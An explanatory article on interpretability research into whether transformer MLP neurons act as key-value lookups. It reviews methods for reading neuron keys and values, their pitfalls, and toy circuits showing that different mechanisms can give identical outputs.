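# MLP neurons as key-value memories in transformers, and how to tell a real lookup from another circuit with the same output

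## What it means to say that a neuron looks something up

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current large language models, have about two-thirds of their parameters in multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, also known as feed-forward layers. One influential reading treats these layers as key-value memories. Each hidden unit, or neuron, pairs an input pattern (the key) with an output (the value), and adds that output to the model's running state when the pattern appears. On this reading, a model may continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" because a neuron looked up the answer. But a model can also produce "Paris" without any such neuron, and the equations of its MLP layers have the same form in both cases.

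### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, by taking that token's row from a table called the embedding matrix. Each position in the text has its own vector, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. After any layer, the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream.

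A transformer layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, applies a linear map to the residual stream at each of them, and adds the weighted average of the results to the stream at the current position. For example, when the model reaches the token "Tower", a head can bring over the information that the previous token was "Eiffel". The MLP works on each position separately, so it can use information from other positions only if attention has already brought it there.

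After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the score for "Paris" is also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each neuron. This makes it meaningful to ask what a single neuron contributed.

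A neuron's response depends on how large its pattern is relative to everything else in the stream, because the model normalises the stream before each part of a layer takes it in, and again before the unembedding. It typically does this by subtracting the average of the stream's numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. Elhage and colleagues fold this step into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor that varies with the input, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), leaves it out of its equations. The simplification is reasonable, but it hides the effect of relative size on the neuron's response.

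### The key-value formula

A neuron has a vector of input weights $k$, a bias $b$ (a single number) and a vector of output weights $v$. Given the normalised stream $x$, it computes the pre-activation $k \cdot x + b$, which is large when $x$ points in the direction of $k$. The ReLU function keeps this number if it is positive and replaces it by zero otherwise. The result, the activation, multiplies $v$. Leaving aside a constant that does not depend on the input, the whole layer is the sum of what its neurons add:

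$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gave this sum its best-known interpretation, in which $k_i$ is a key, $v_i$ is a value, and the activation is the coefficient that multiplies the value when the layer retrieves it. The model studied in the paper has 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, which gives 65,536 key-value pairs.

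Here, "key" always means the input weight vector of one neuron, and "value" means its output weight vector. These differ from the keys and values of attention heads. In the literature on model editing, "key" often means the activations of the whole layer and "value" means the layer's whole output, as in *MuEdit* (2026).

A layer small enough to work by hand has two neurons and a residual stream of four numbers. The first number is 1 if attention has brought over the information that the previous token is "Eiffel", and the second is 1 if the current token is "Tower". The unembedding takes the third as the score for "Paris" and the fourth as the score for "London". (Real models seldom give a concept its own coordinate; they use directions that cut across all the coordinates. The arithmetic is the same.)

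Neuron 1 has the key (1, 1, 0, 0), the bias −1 and the value (0, 0, 2, 0). Neuron 2 has the key (−1, 1, 0, 0), no bias and the value (0, 0, 0, 3).

| Input | Pre-activation of neuron 1 | Pre-activation of neuron 2 | Added to "Paris" | Added to "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eiffel Tower" | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "the Tower" | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 3 |
| "Eiffel", then another word | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
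| neither word | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 activates only for the full phrase. Its bias is set so that either word alone brings the pre-activation up to zero, and both together push it above zero. This is the behaviour people mean by a lookup.

The comparison with a memory is older than the work of Geva and colleagues. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, took the MLP layer, dropped the biases and put a softmax in place of the ReLU. The result is an attention layer whose keys and values are fixed weights, where ordinary attention computes them from the text:

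$$\mathrm{Memory}(x) = \sum_i \frac{e^{k_i \cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{k_j \cdot x}}\, v_i$$

Geva and colleagues point out that the two formulas differ only in the function applied to $k_i \cdot x$. In a softmax memory the coefficients add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and the memory always returns something. With the two neurons above, "Eiffel Tower" gives the scores 2 and 0, hence the coefficients 0.88 and 0.12, and the memory adds 1.76 to "Paris" and 0.36 to "London". A text with neither word gives two scores of zero and two coefficients of one half, so the memory still adds 1 to "Paris" and 1.5 to "London". The ReLU layer adds nothing for such a text, and it can also return several entries at full strength at once.

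Sukhbaatar and colleagues then merged these fixed keys and values into the attention layer. On a benchmark of Wikipedia text, a merged network with 114 million parameters matched a transformer with 209 million. Replacing ReLU with softmax without merging the layers did less well. So an explicit memory can do an MLP layer's job, but as Geva and colleagues remark, this reveals little about what the MLP layers of an ordinary transformer do.

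### Why the formula is not evidence of a lookup

The key-value formula holds for every MLP layer of this shape, even one with random weights. For example, two neurons with no bias, keys $k$ and $-k$, and values $v$ and $-v$ together add $(k \cdot x)\,v$ to the stream for every input $x$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$. This is a linear map with no threshold and no pattern to recognise, but one can still write it as two keys and two values.

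Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Locas*, call the MLP layer a "soft look-up table" based on its formula, before any experiment. This is enough for their purpose, which is to write new entries into a model. They add a neuron, set its key to the current normalised input, and point its value in the direction that makes the desired next token more probable. That neuron is a lookup by construction. An MLP layer can therefore hold an entry, but it remains open whether training put one in any particular neuron of a given model.

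*MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) trains models whose MLP layers work as literal lookup tables. Each layer receives only the embedding of the current token and nothing that attention has gathered, so it has one possible output per token in the vocabulary, and one can compute all of these in advance and store them on disk. In an ordinary transformer, the key is compared with a context-dependent mixture of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. The literal table predicts text less well than the ordinary design, and the paper also introduces a hybrid that gives some of the MLP parameters access to context again, to narrow the gap. MLP layers therefore seem to be useful partly because they respond to context.

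### Three claims of rising strength

"MLP neurons are key-value memories" can mean three things, and much confusion comes from offering evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

The *rewriting claim* is that the layer can be written as a sum of keys and values. It would be false if the value vectors themselves changed with the input. One can check it by reading the model's code, without experimenting on the trained model. Many recent models, including Llama-3 and Qwen3, use gated neurons, which replace the ReLU term with a product of two readings of the input. The layer can still be written as a sum, as *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) explains, but a single key no longer determines each value's coefficient.

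The *pattern claim* is that a particular neuron responds to a recognisable pattern and that its value raises the score of a related output. Trigger inputs contain the full pattern ("Eiffel Tower"), and near-miss inputs contain only part of it ("the Tower"). The claim is false if the inputs that activate the neuron most have nothing in common, or if its value promotes tokens unrelated to the pattern. It is also false if the neuron activates just as strongly on near-miss inputs as on trigger inputs, because it then detects something simpler than the pattern.

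Researchers disagree about how many neurons meet this standard. Geva and colleagues' annotators found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons they sampled. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), an annotator examined 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using the ten texts that activated each neuron most. The annotator saw no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons. Six responded to surface features such as a particular word, and eight to something conceptual. These proportions are rough because they come from one person's judgement of one layer.

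The same paper also tested automatic labelling, in which a language model summarises the texts on which a neuron is active and then uses the summary to predict where else the neuron will be active. A perfect score is 1. Neurons in the trained layer scored 0.710 on average, and neurons in a randomly initialised layer scored 0.679. The gap was wider in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, at 0.751 against 0.656, but in both models the reported margins of error, around 0.25 either way, are larger than the gap. A random neuron also responds to some tokens more than to others, which is probably enough to make a summary of the texts that activate it most fairly predictive. A good label is therefore weak evidence for the pattern claim and no evidence for any stronger claim.

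The *dependence claim* is that the model's answer on the trigger inputs depends on this neuron. The natural test is ablation, replacing the neuron's activation with zero or its average and running the model again. If the answer stays the same, the claim as stated is false, even if the neuron passes every test of the pattern claim.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, re-examined the proposal that a handful of MLP neurons hold a given fact. They found that changing the activations of neurons identified by the standard method shifts the output probabilities but has only a limited effect on which answer ranks first. There is also a general reason to expect a single neuron to have little effect. Geva and colleagues counted hundreds of active neurons per layer on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the token that the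 layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons. A drop in the answer's probability after ablation is not enough to identify a lookup, because ablating a neuron that only amplifies an answer already in the residual stream would also cause one. A neuron should be called a "lookup neuron" only if it is active on its trigger inputs and its own value supplies the answer there.

### The obvious rivals: linear routes

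A linear route is any path from input to output that does not pass through a neuron's activation function. The shortest runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with only this path. Its predictions depend only on the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows each other token in the training text. Every transformer contains this path, and in larger models it often carries pairings such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The product of the embedding and unembedding matrices is a table with one row for each token and one column for each possible next token, so this path is in a sense a lookup too, though no neuron takes part in it.

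Attention heads supply the other linear routes. Where a head takes its information from depends non-linearly on the text, but the head then applies a fixed linear map to that information. To make this precise, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model without MLP layers once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the tokens.

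Linear routes can be detected because they have trouble with combinations. In Elhage and colleagues' example, one attention head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". What the head writes depends only on the word it attends to, "keep", so it must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at".

Suppose the small model above had no neurons, and "Eiffel" and "Tower" each added 1 to the score for "Paris" by a linear route. The full phrase would get 2, the same as neuron 1 gives it, so measuring the output on "Eiffel Tower" alone could not tell the two models apart. They differ on the near-miss inputs, where a single word adds 1 in the linear model and nothing through neuron 1. A model can also have both mechanisms, in which case their contributions add up in the residual stream, and the neuron may be a real lookup for an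 answer that the model would have given anyway.

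## Finding what triggers a neuron and what it writes

To test the pattern claim for one neuron, researchers have to find out what its key responds to and what its value adds. They usually read the key by running text through the model and seeing what activates the neuron. They usually read the value by comparing it with the model's output vocabulary, which requires no input text.

### Reading the key from the texts that activate it

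To find a neuron's key, researchers run the model over a large corpus, record the neuron's activation at every position, and keep the texts with the highest activations. They look for something these texts have in common and give it a name, such as "ends with 'Tower'". Then they edit those texts, or write new ones, and check whether the activation changes as it should if the name is right.

Researchers often skip the editing step, but the other three steps can't replace it, because top examples don't show which words had to be absent. In the small model above, neuron 2 activates on "Tower" unless the previous token is "Eiffel". Its top examples might end in "the Tower", "Blackpool Tower" and "Water Tower", so almost anyone would label it "ends with 'Tower'". That label is wrong for "Eiffel Tower", but a researcher finds this out only by putting "Eiffel" before "Tower" and seeing the activation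 fall to zero. Neuron 1's top examples all contain "Eiffel Tower", but they would look much the same if the neuron responded to "Eiffel" alone, because "Eiffel" seldom appears without "Tower".

Geva and colleagues established the key-value reading in an experiment published in 2020. They used a 16-layer model trained to predict Wikipedia text, drew 10 neurons at random from each layer, and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. ("I love dogs" has three prefixes, which are "I", "I love" and the whole sentence.) For each neuron, they gave the 25 prefixes with the highest activation to a graduate student in language processing, who looked for patterns shared by at least three of them. The student classified each pattern as shallow (a recurring word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic).

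The annotators found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, and 65–80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1–9, and semantic ones from layer 10 upwards. One neuron in layer 1 responded most to prefixes ending in "substitutes". A neuron in layer 6 responded to prefixes about the military that end in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows.

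The paper prints the full list for a neuron in layer 5. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end in the word "press", sometimes as a verb ("The first player would press") and sometimes as a noun ("Groening told the press"). One is about news. The annotator gave the other three no label, and two of them end in "switched". "Ends with 'press'" describes this list well, though the neuron also responds strongly to something the annotator could not name.

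Geva and colleagues edited inputs for a larger sample of 100 neurons per layer. They removed the first token, the last token or a random one from each neuron's top 50 prefixes. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, though its effect was smaller in the upper layers. This supports the general trend from shallow patterns to semantic ones, but it does not test any particular label. Testing a label would require edits aimed at it, such as replacing "press" with "push", and new texts that fit the label but were not in the top 25.

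Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied a stricter standard to the OPT models, an open family with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used more than five million tokens of mixed text, including Wikipedia, code and forum posts. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either on or off, and they counted every activation instead of only the highest. They called a neuron a token detector if, for some group of at most five tokens, it was on at least 95% of the times that each token appeared and the group accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". A list of top examples cannot show that a neuron meets both conditions.

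The same study found neurons for which the procedure fails. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a sample of 20 million tokens. They may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, or to nothing, so they have no top examples to label. Other neurons respond to the position of a token in the text. The second layer of the smallest model has ten of these, which together cover every position. An annotator might well find a topic in the top texts for such a neuron, even though it responds to position.

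### What the top examples leave out

Geva and colleagues tested the model on 4,000 prefixes that it had not seen in training and found that a typical prefix activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, or 10–50% of the layer. So the average neuron in a layer is active on 10–50% of prefixes. The training text has more than 100 million tokens, so an average neuron is active at ten million positions or more, and the annotators saw 25 of them. Very few prefixes end in "press", so a neuron that is active on a tenth of all text must also respond to other things. Some neurons may activate rarely despite this average, and many of the other activations may be too small to matter.

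*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured how much weaker activations matter in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Oikarinen and Weng ablated each channel, the equivalent of a neuron in this network, and recorded how much the accuracy and the loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The 100 images with the highest activation accounted for about 1.5% of a channel's total effect, the top tenth for 31%, and the top half for 77%. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a description based on its top images would be correct but would miss half of its behaviour.

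The total adds up the size of every change, whether it helps or hurts, so many trivial effects can outweigh a few important ones. The result also comes from an image model. The measurement can still test a supposed lookup, because a lookup neuron should give the opposite result. With ReLU, replacing the activation by zero changes nothing on inputs where it is already zero, so a neuron that is active only on its trigger inputs must have its whole effect there. If most of the effect occurs on other inputs, the label does not describe what the neuron does.

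A second weakness of labeling a neuron by its top-activating examples is that the pattern can depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT over four collections of sentences and looked at the ten in each that activated each unit most. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out documents and other objects. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

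They then repeated the exercise with random directions in place of units. Two annotators judged each list, and both found a pattern for 80% of the units, 82% of the random directions, and 14% of the lists of ten randomly drawn sentences. Top sentences therefore have more in common than chance would produce, but this is equally true of random directions, which nobody has any reason to think the model uses.

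Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by noting that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, which a simple linear classifier can pick out, so each supplies a different group of neighbours. The annotators added some noise, since one found patterns almost three times as often as another.

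This experiment tested coordinates of BERT's final output, and MLP neurons may be less prone to the illusion. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, and Voita and colleagues argue that this encourages training to align meaningful features with individual neurons. Nothing comparable acts on the separate coordinates of the residual stream. But the top texts for an MLP neuron are chosen in the same way, so a pattern they share is still weak evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

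Using mixed text makes a neuron's top prompts depend less on one corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that predict one particular next token, uses The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. The top prompts for each case in the paper came from at least two of these datasets. The paper acknowledges that the dependence could remain for a neuron that reaches its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

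Other remedies look for several patterns instead of one. Most automated labelling, according to *Circuit Insights* (2025), produces one description of a neuron from the texts that activate it most. One variant samples texts from the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five clusters and describes each cluster separately. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also separates the concepts a neuron responds to, then revises each description by checking it against the neuron's measured activations. The resulting descriptions match the activations significantly better than descriptions written in a single pass. These methods would probably have caught the skiing and the dogs. They would be less likely to catch the exception for "Eiffel", because clustering leaves out the texts that fail to activate a neuron.

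### Reading the value through the unembedding

To find what a neuron writes, we take the dot product of its value $v$ with each token's row $u_t$ in the unembedding matrix and rank the tokens by the result. In the small model, neuron 1's value gives "Paris" a score of 2 and "London" a score of 0. The activation $a$ multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the ranking is the same for every input that activates the neuron.

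The scores translate into probabilities in a simple way. If the stream is $x$ before the neuron adds its output, and one reads off a prediction right there, then

$$p(t) \propto e^{u_t \cdot x} \cdot e^{a\,(u_t \cdot v)}$$

With a score of 0.5 and an activation of 2, the neuron multiplies a token's weight by $e^1$, or about 2.7, before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1. Because of this rescaling, a positive score does not guarantee that the token becomes more probable. That depends on how its score compares with the other tokens' scores. If the neuron gives every token the same score, the probabilities don't change.

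If neurons store associations, a neuron's value should promote whatever tends to follow its key's pattern. Geva and colleagues (2020) checked this for every neuron in the model. They took the prefix that activated each neuron most and checked whether the next token in the text was also the value's top token. In layers 1–10 it almost never was. Agreement rose from layer 11 onward, reaching a maximum of 3.5%. A token picked at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would agree 0.0004% of the time.

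Uniform chance is too weak a baseline for the 3.5% match rate, because next tokens are far from uniformly distributed. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English text, so a neuron whose value happened to promote "the" would match the next token in its top example about 5% of the time without storing anything. A fairer baseline would compare each value with the top example of some other neuron. Even at face value, the figure means that more than 96% of the neurons in the best layer do not match.

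However, the test is very strict because it requires one exact token after one text. A neuron that responds to talk of drinks and promotes "coffee" fails if the text continues with "tea". So the low figure does not show that most values are unrelated to their keys.

Geva and colleagues then examined the 100 values that put the highest probability on their top token. Of these, 97 were in layers 11–16. For 46 of the 100, the value's top token followed at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes. This test is lenient, since one matching prefix is enough. Among the paper's examples, a value that promotes "part" matched 92% of the 50 prefixes and one that promotes "line" matched 84%, but the values for "jail" and "extratropical" matched only 4%, or two prefixes. The neurons for "part" and "line" do look like entries in a memory of common phrases ("in large part", "ship of the line"). But these 100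 are 0.15% of the model's neurons and were selected for being confident, so they show that such neurons exist but provide very little evidence about the typical neuron.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) replaced the exact match with a looser test of whether a value's top tokens have anything in common. Annotators looked for patterns shared by at least four of a value's top 30 tokens, in 160 values from the same Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2. This time there was a control, a set of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the real values' top tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, against 22.7% for the random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 value promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda",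 and another promotes "which", "whose" and "whom". For the Wikipedia model's random vectors, the annotators recognised only groups of names, which make up a large part of its vocabulary.

This is better evidence than any labelling of keys described so far, because the control shows that people don't see patterns in just any list. But it covers only the value half of the pattern claim, since a neuron whose value promotes drinks may respond to something unrelated.

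The 2022 study also tested whether such readings predict what happens when a neuron is on. It selected ten GPT-2 values that promote words like "safe" and "thank", and held the activations of those neurons at 3, a relatively high level. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Reading a value through the unembedding therefore gives some accurate information about its effect on the output. Because the experiment fixed the activations, it does not show when the model would turn these neurons on itself.

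Looking at what a neuron writes can also help find inputs that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports a feature from a separately trained sparse network that seemed dead because no text had activated it. Its output tokens suggested a description involving video games and their players, and text written from that description activated it. The same approach might find inputs that activate some of the silent neurons in OPT.

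### Why a layer's output differs from its neurons' values

Even if we read one neuron's value correctly, we learn little about what the layer adds, because so many neurons are active at once. The layer's top token is usually not the top token of any of its neurons (see the previous section). This can happen simply because the layer sums its neurons' outputs. Suppose one active neuron adds 3 to "Paris" and 2 to "Rome", and another adds 3 to "London" and 2 to "Rome". The layer then adds 4 to "Rome" and only 3 to each of the others, although neither neuron has "Rome" as its top token.

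When at least one neuron's top token matches the layer's, the prediction is mostly an easy one. In these cases, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and 43% of the prefixes had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may store very common patterns in single neurons and combine neurons to produce the rest.

More recent models also spread a layer's output over many neurons, so a single strongly active neuron usually contributes little to it. Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons at each position. These accounted for 16% of the variance in the output of a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and 24% in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

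The layer's output is added to a stream that may already favour some token. In the 2020 experiments, the stream's top token usually stayed the same after an MLP layer added its output, even though the layer on its own favoured a different one. About a third of the model's final predictions were already the stream's top token in the lowest few layers. When the top token did change, it rarely became the one the MLP layer favoured and was usually a third token, as with "Rome" above. In 34 of 100 last-layer changes inspected by hand, the new token was related to the old one, such as "earlier" in place of "later".

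### Tokens that a value pushes down

Geva and colleagues (2022) tested whether a token reaches first place because neurons raise its score or because they lower its rivals' scores. They took the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer and recorded the scores these gave to tokens that had just taken first place and kept it until the end, and to tokens that had just lost it. In a 24-layer version of GPT-2, the winning tokens received an average score of 1.3 from these neurons, and their highest single score averaged 8.5. The losing tokens received an average of 0.1, with highest and lowest scores of similar size (4.0 and −3.6). So tokens mostly lose first place because another token overtakes them. The last few layers are an exception, since a small group of value vectors there strongly lowers the leading token's score.

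Looking only at the top promoted tokens would also hide the tokens that a neuron suppresses. Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of token detectors suppress the tokens that activate them. In the 66-billion-parameter model, a neuron that responds to "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and "weather" itself is among the tokens it suppresses most. This makes sense because the model has to turn a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next. If ablating this neuron changes the output, the cause may be the missing association with "patterns", or it may be that "weather" now remains in the residual stream.

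*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) separates the two cases by the distribution of a value's scores over the whole vocabulary. A value that strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest has high kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. The neuron is a prediction neuron if the extreme scores are mostly positive and a suppression neuron if they are mostly negative. The paper finds similar results in GPT-2 and in the Pythia models, another open family.

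### Values that the vocabulary does not describe

Ranking tokens by their scores assumes that a value means the same thing wherever it enters the stream. Geva and colleagues call this assumption naive, and the near-zero agreement in layers 1–10 may result from it. A neuron in layer 3 contributes to the output scores directly, but its value also passes through all the later layers. Its main effect may be to raise the pre-activation of a neuron in layer 9 above zero. The direction that does this best depends on the later neuron's key and need not resemble the unembedding of any token. A researcher who reads only the token ranking might conclude that the layer-3 neuron stores nothing, or might mistake tokens with small, irrelevant scores for its content.

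Some early values are readable. Annotators in the 2022 study found concepts among the top tokens in every layer, and the "weather" neuron is in layer 5 of its model. The two results are compatible, because a list of tokens can be coherent without including the next token. An early value that promotes words for drinks may give later layers the information that the text is about drinks.

Ranking tokens by their scores also fails to explain what some late values do. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes entropy neurons, whose values are unusually long but nearly perpendicular to the unembedding. Every token gets a score close to zero, so the ranking contains almost no information. The neuron can still affect the output through the final normalisation. Adding a long vector makes the residual stream larger, so the model divides everything in it by a larger number, which shrinks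 the differences between token scores.

### Reading a neuron from its weights alone

A corpus can be misleading about what triggers a neuron, and a single token ranking mixes together everything that the neuron's value promotes. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) addresses both problems with ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weight vector into several readable parts without running the model.

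The method relies on kurtosis. Imagine a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a weight vector that gives a score of 1 to ten words for drinks and ten legal terms, and 0 to everything else. The kurtosis of these scores is about 495, on the scale where a bell curve has 0. A vector that scored only the ten drinks would have a kurtosis of about 995. Turning the original vector towards a single concept therefore raises the kurtosis, and a computer can search for such turns automatically. For a weight vector $w$ and a rotated version $v$, ROTATE minimises

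$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(v)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $\mathrm{Kurt}(v)$ is the kurtosis of the token scores of $v$. The first term rewards a peaked distribution, the cosine keeps $v$ close to the original vector, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Once the search has found one direction, the method masks the tokens that stand out in it and starts again, 50 times for each weight vector. The researchers call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

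Some independent evidence supports treating high kurtosis as a sign that a neuron encodes a single concept. Earlier work had identified single-concept neurons in two open models, and their median kurtosis is higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95% in the other. In a model whose training history is public, kurtosis starts near zero and rises sharply early in training, so it is learned.

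Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neurons in these models read the input with two vectors, and the input tests used only one of them, the gate. A language model wrote a description of each channel, then 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. This is the editing step of the key procedure, applied on a large scale. In Llama, 71% of the channels passed in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22. In Gemma, just under half passed in both layers. Random channels passed 17–25% of the time, and components from sparse autoencoders passed 33–49% of the time.

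They also removed single channels from the gate vector. Removing the channel that best matched an input brought the neuron's activation on that input close to zero, while removing another channel left it almost unchanged. The drop is partly built into the design, since removing the best-matching direction is bound to lower the match. The small effect of removing other channels is more informative, and suggests that a neuron's different triggers are separable. On the output side, removing a channel from the value cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87–90% when the researchers had the model put the vector into words. Both tests concern the neuron's own activation and value, not whether the model's answers depend on them.

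ROTATE still relies on the vocabulary assumption, since it searches for directions that are peaked over the vocabulary. The experiments use layers where the assumption is reasonable. They include layer 4 of Gemma, because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, but for Llama they use only middle-to-late layers. The method gains most over chance in those layers. Finding a channel requires no text, but describing it uses the texts that activate it most as well as its top tokens.

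A final comparison, on 150 MLP neurons in Llama, also bears on the problem of top examples. The researchers combined each neuron's channel descriptions into one and compared it with a strong existing description based on top-activating texts. Another language model judged which better explained why a given text activated the neuron. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, the ROTATE description won 63–69% of the comparisons, a larger margin than on the top 100. Against descriptions that combined top texts with the top tokens of the neuron's input weights, ROTATE was nearly level on the top 100 and clearly ahead on ranks 100 to 500. This is what one would expect if descriptions from top examples fit the peak of a neuron's range and become less accurate below it. However, ranks 100 to 500 are still near the peak, and the comparison did not cover the weak activations that make up most of an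 ordinary neuron's activity.

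## Why different circuits can give the same output

Suppose a model should raise the score of "basketball" after a text about Michael Jordan, but not after one about the swimmer Michael Phelps or the politician Barbara Jordan. Let $a$ be 1 if the first name is "Michael" and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the surname is "Jordan" and 0 otherwise. The model should compute the logical AND of $a$ and $b$, adding 1 to the score when both are 1 and nothing otherwise.

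A linear route alone cannot handle this combination. Its score has the form $pa + qb + r$, so if it is 0 for either name alone and for neither, it is also 0 for both. Adding one non-linear neuron is enough, and that neuron does not have to recognise "Michael Jordan".

In the lookup circuit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, a neuron activates only when both names are present and adds 1. It works like neuron 1 in the Eiffel Tower example.

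In the cancelling circuit, $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, a linear route adds 1 after every "Michael", and a neuron that activates on "Michael" without "Jordan" subtracts that 1.

In the flipped circuit, $(a+b-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, a linear route adds 1 for each name and subtracts a constant 1. This gives the right score except when neither name is present, when it gives −1. In that case the neuron activates and adds 1, which brings the score to 0.

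| Input | $a$, $b$ | Lookup circuit | Cancelling circuit | Flipped circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1, 1 | neuron on: 1 | neuron off: 1 − 0 = 1 | neuron off: 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1, 0 | neuron off: 0 | neuron on: 1 − 1 = 0 | neuron off: 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Barbara Jordan | 0, 1 | neuron off: 0 | neuron off: 0 − 0 = 0 | neuron off: 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Serena Williams | 0, 0 | neuron off: 0 | neuron off: 0 − 0 = 0 | neuron on: −1 + 1 = 0 |

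All three circuits give the right score for all four inputs, and in each circuit the neuron is on for exactly one input. A linear route has three coefficients, so it can match any three of the four required scores, and the neuron only has to correct the remaining one. For example, in a fourth circuit, $b-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, a linear route adds 1 after every "Jordan" and the neuron cancels it for Barbara Jordan. Other circuits also give the right scores, such as two duplicate neurons that each add one half, a neuron that amplifies an answer from an earlier layer, or a hash that first mixes the two names into one code.

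Only the lookup circuit contains a lookup neuron. In the cancelling and flipped circuits, the neuron is off on "Michael Jordan" and the linear route supplies the whole score. Reading values through the unembedding would not distinguish the flipped neuron from the lookup neuron, because both have the same value, which promotes "basketball". Their keys point in opposite directions, and the flipped neuron is on for nearly all text because nearly all text mentions neither name.

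### Flipping a neuron's sign

The lookup circuit and the flipped circuit compute the same function. Rearranging the identity that makes a pair of opposite neurons linear gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$$

The last term is 0 when $z$ is positive and cancels $z$ when $z$ is negative. Setting $z = a+b-1$ turns the lookup circuit into the flipped one. The two circuits therefore give the same output for all real values of $a$ and $b$, not just 0 and 1, so no experiment that varies the inputs and records only the outputs can tell them apart.

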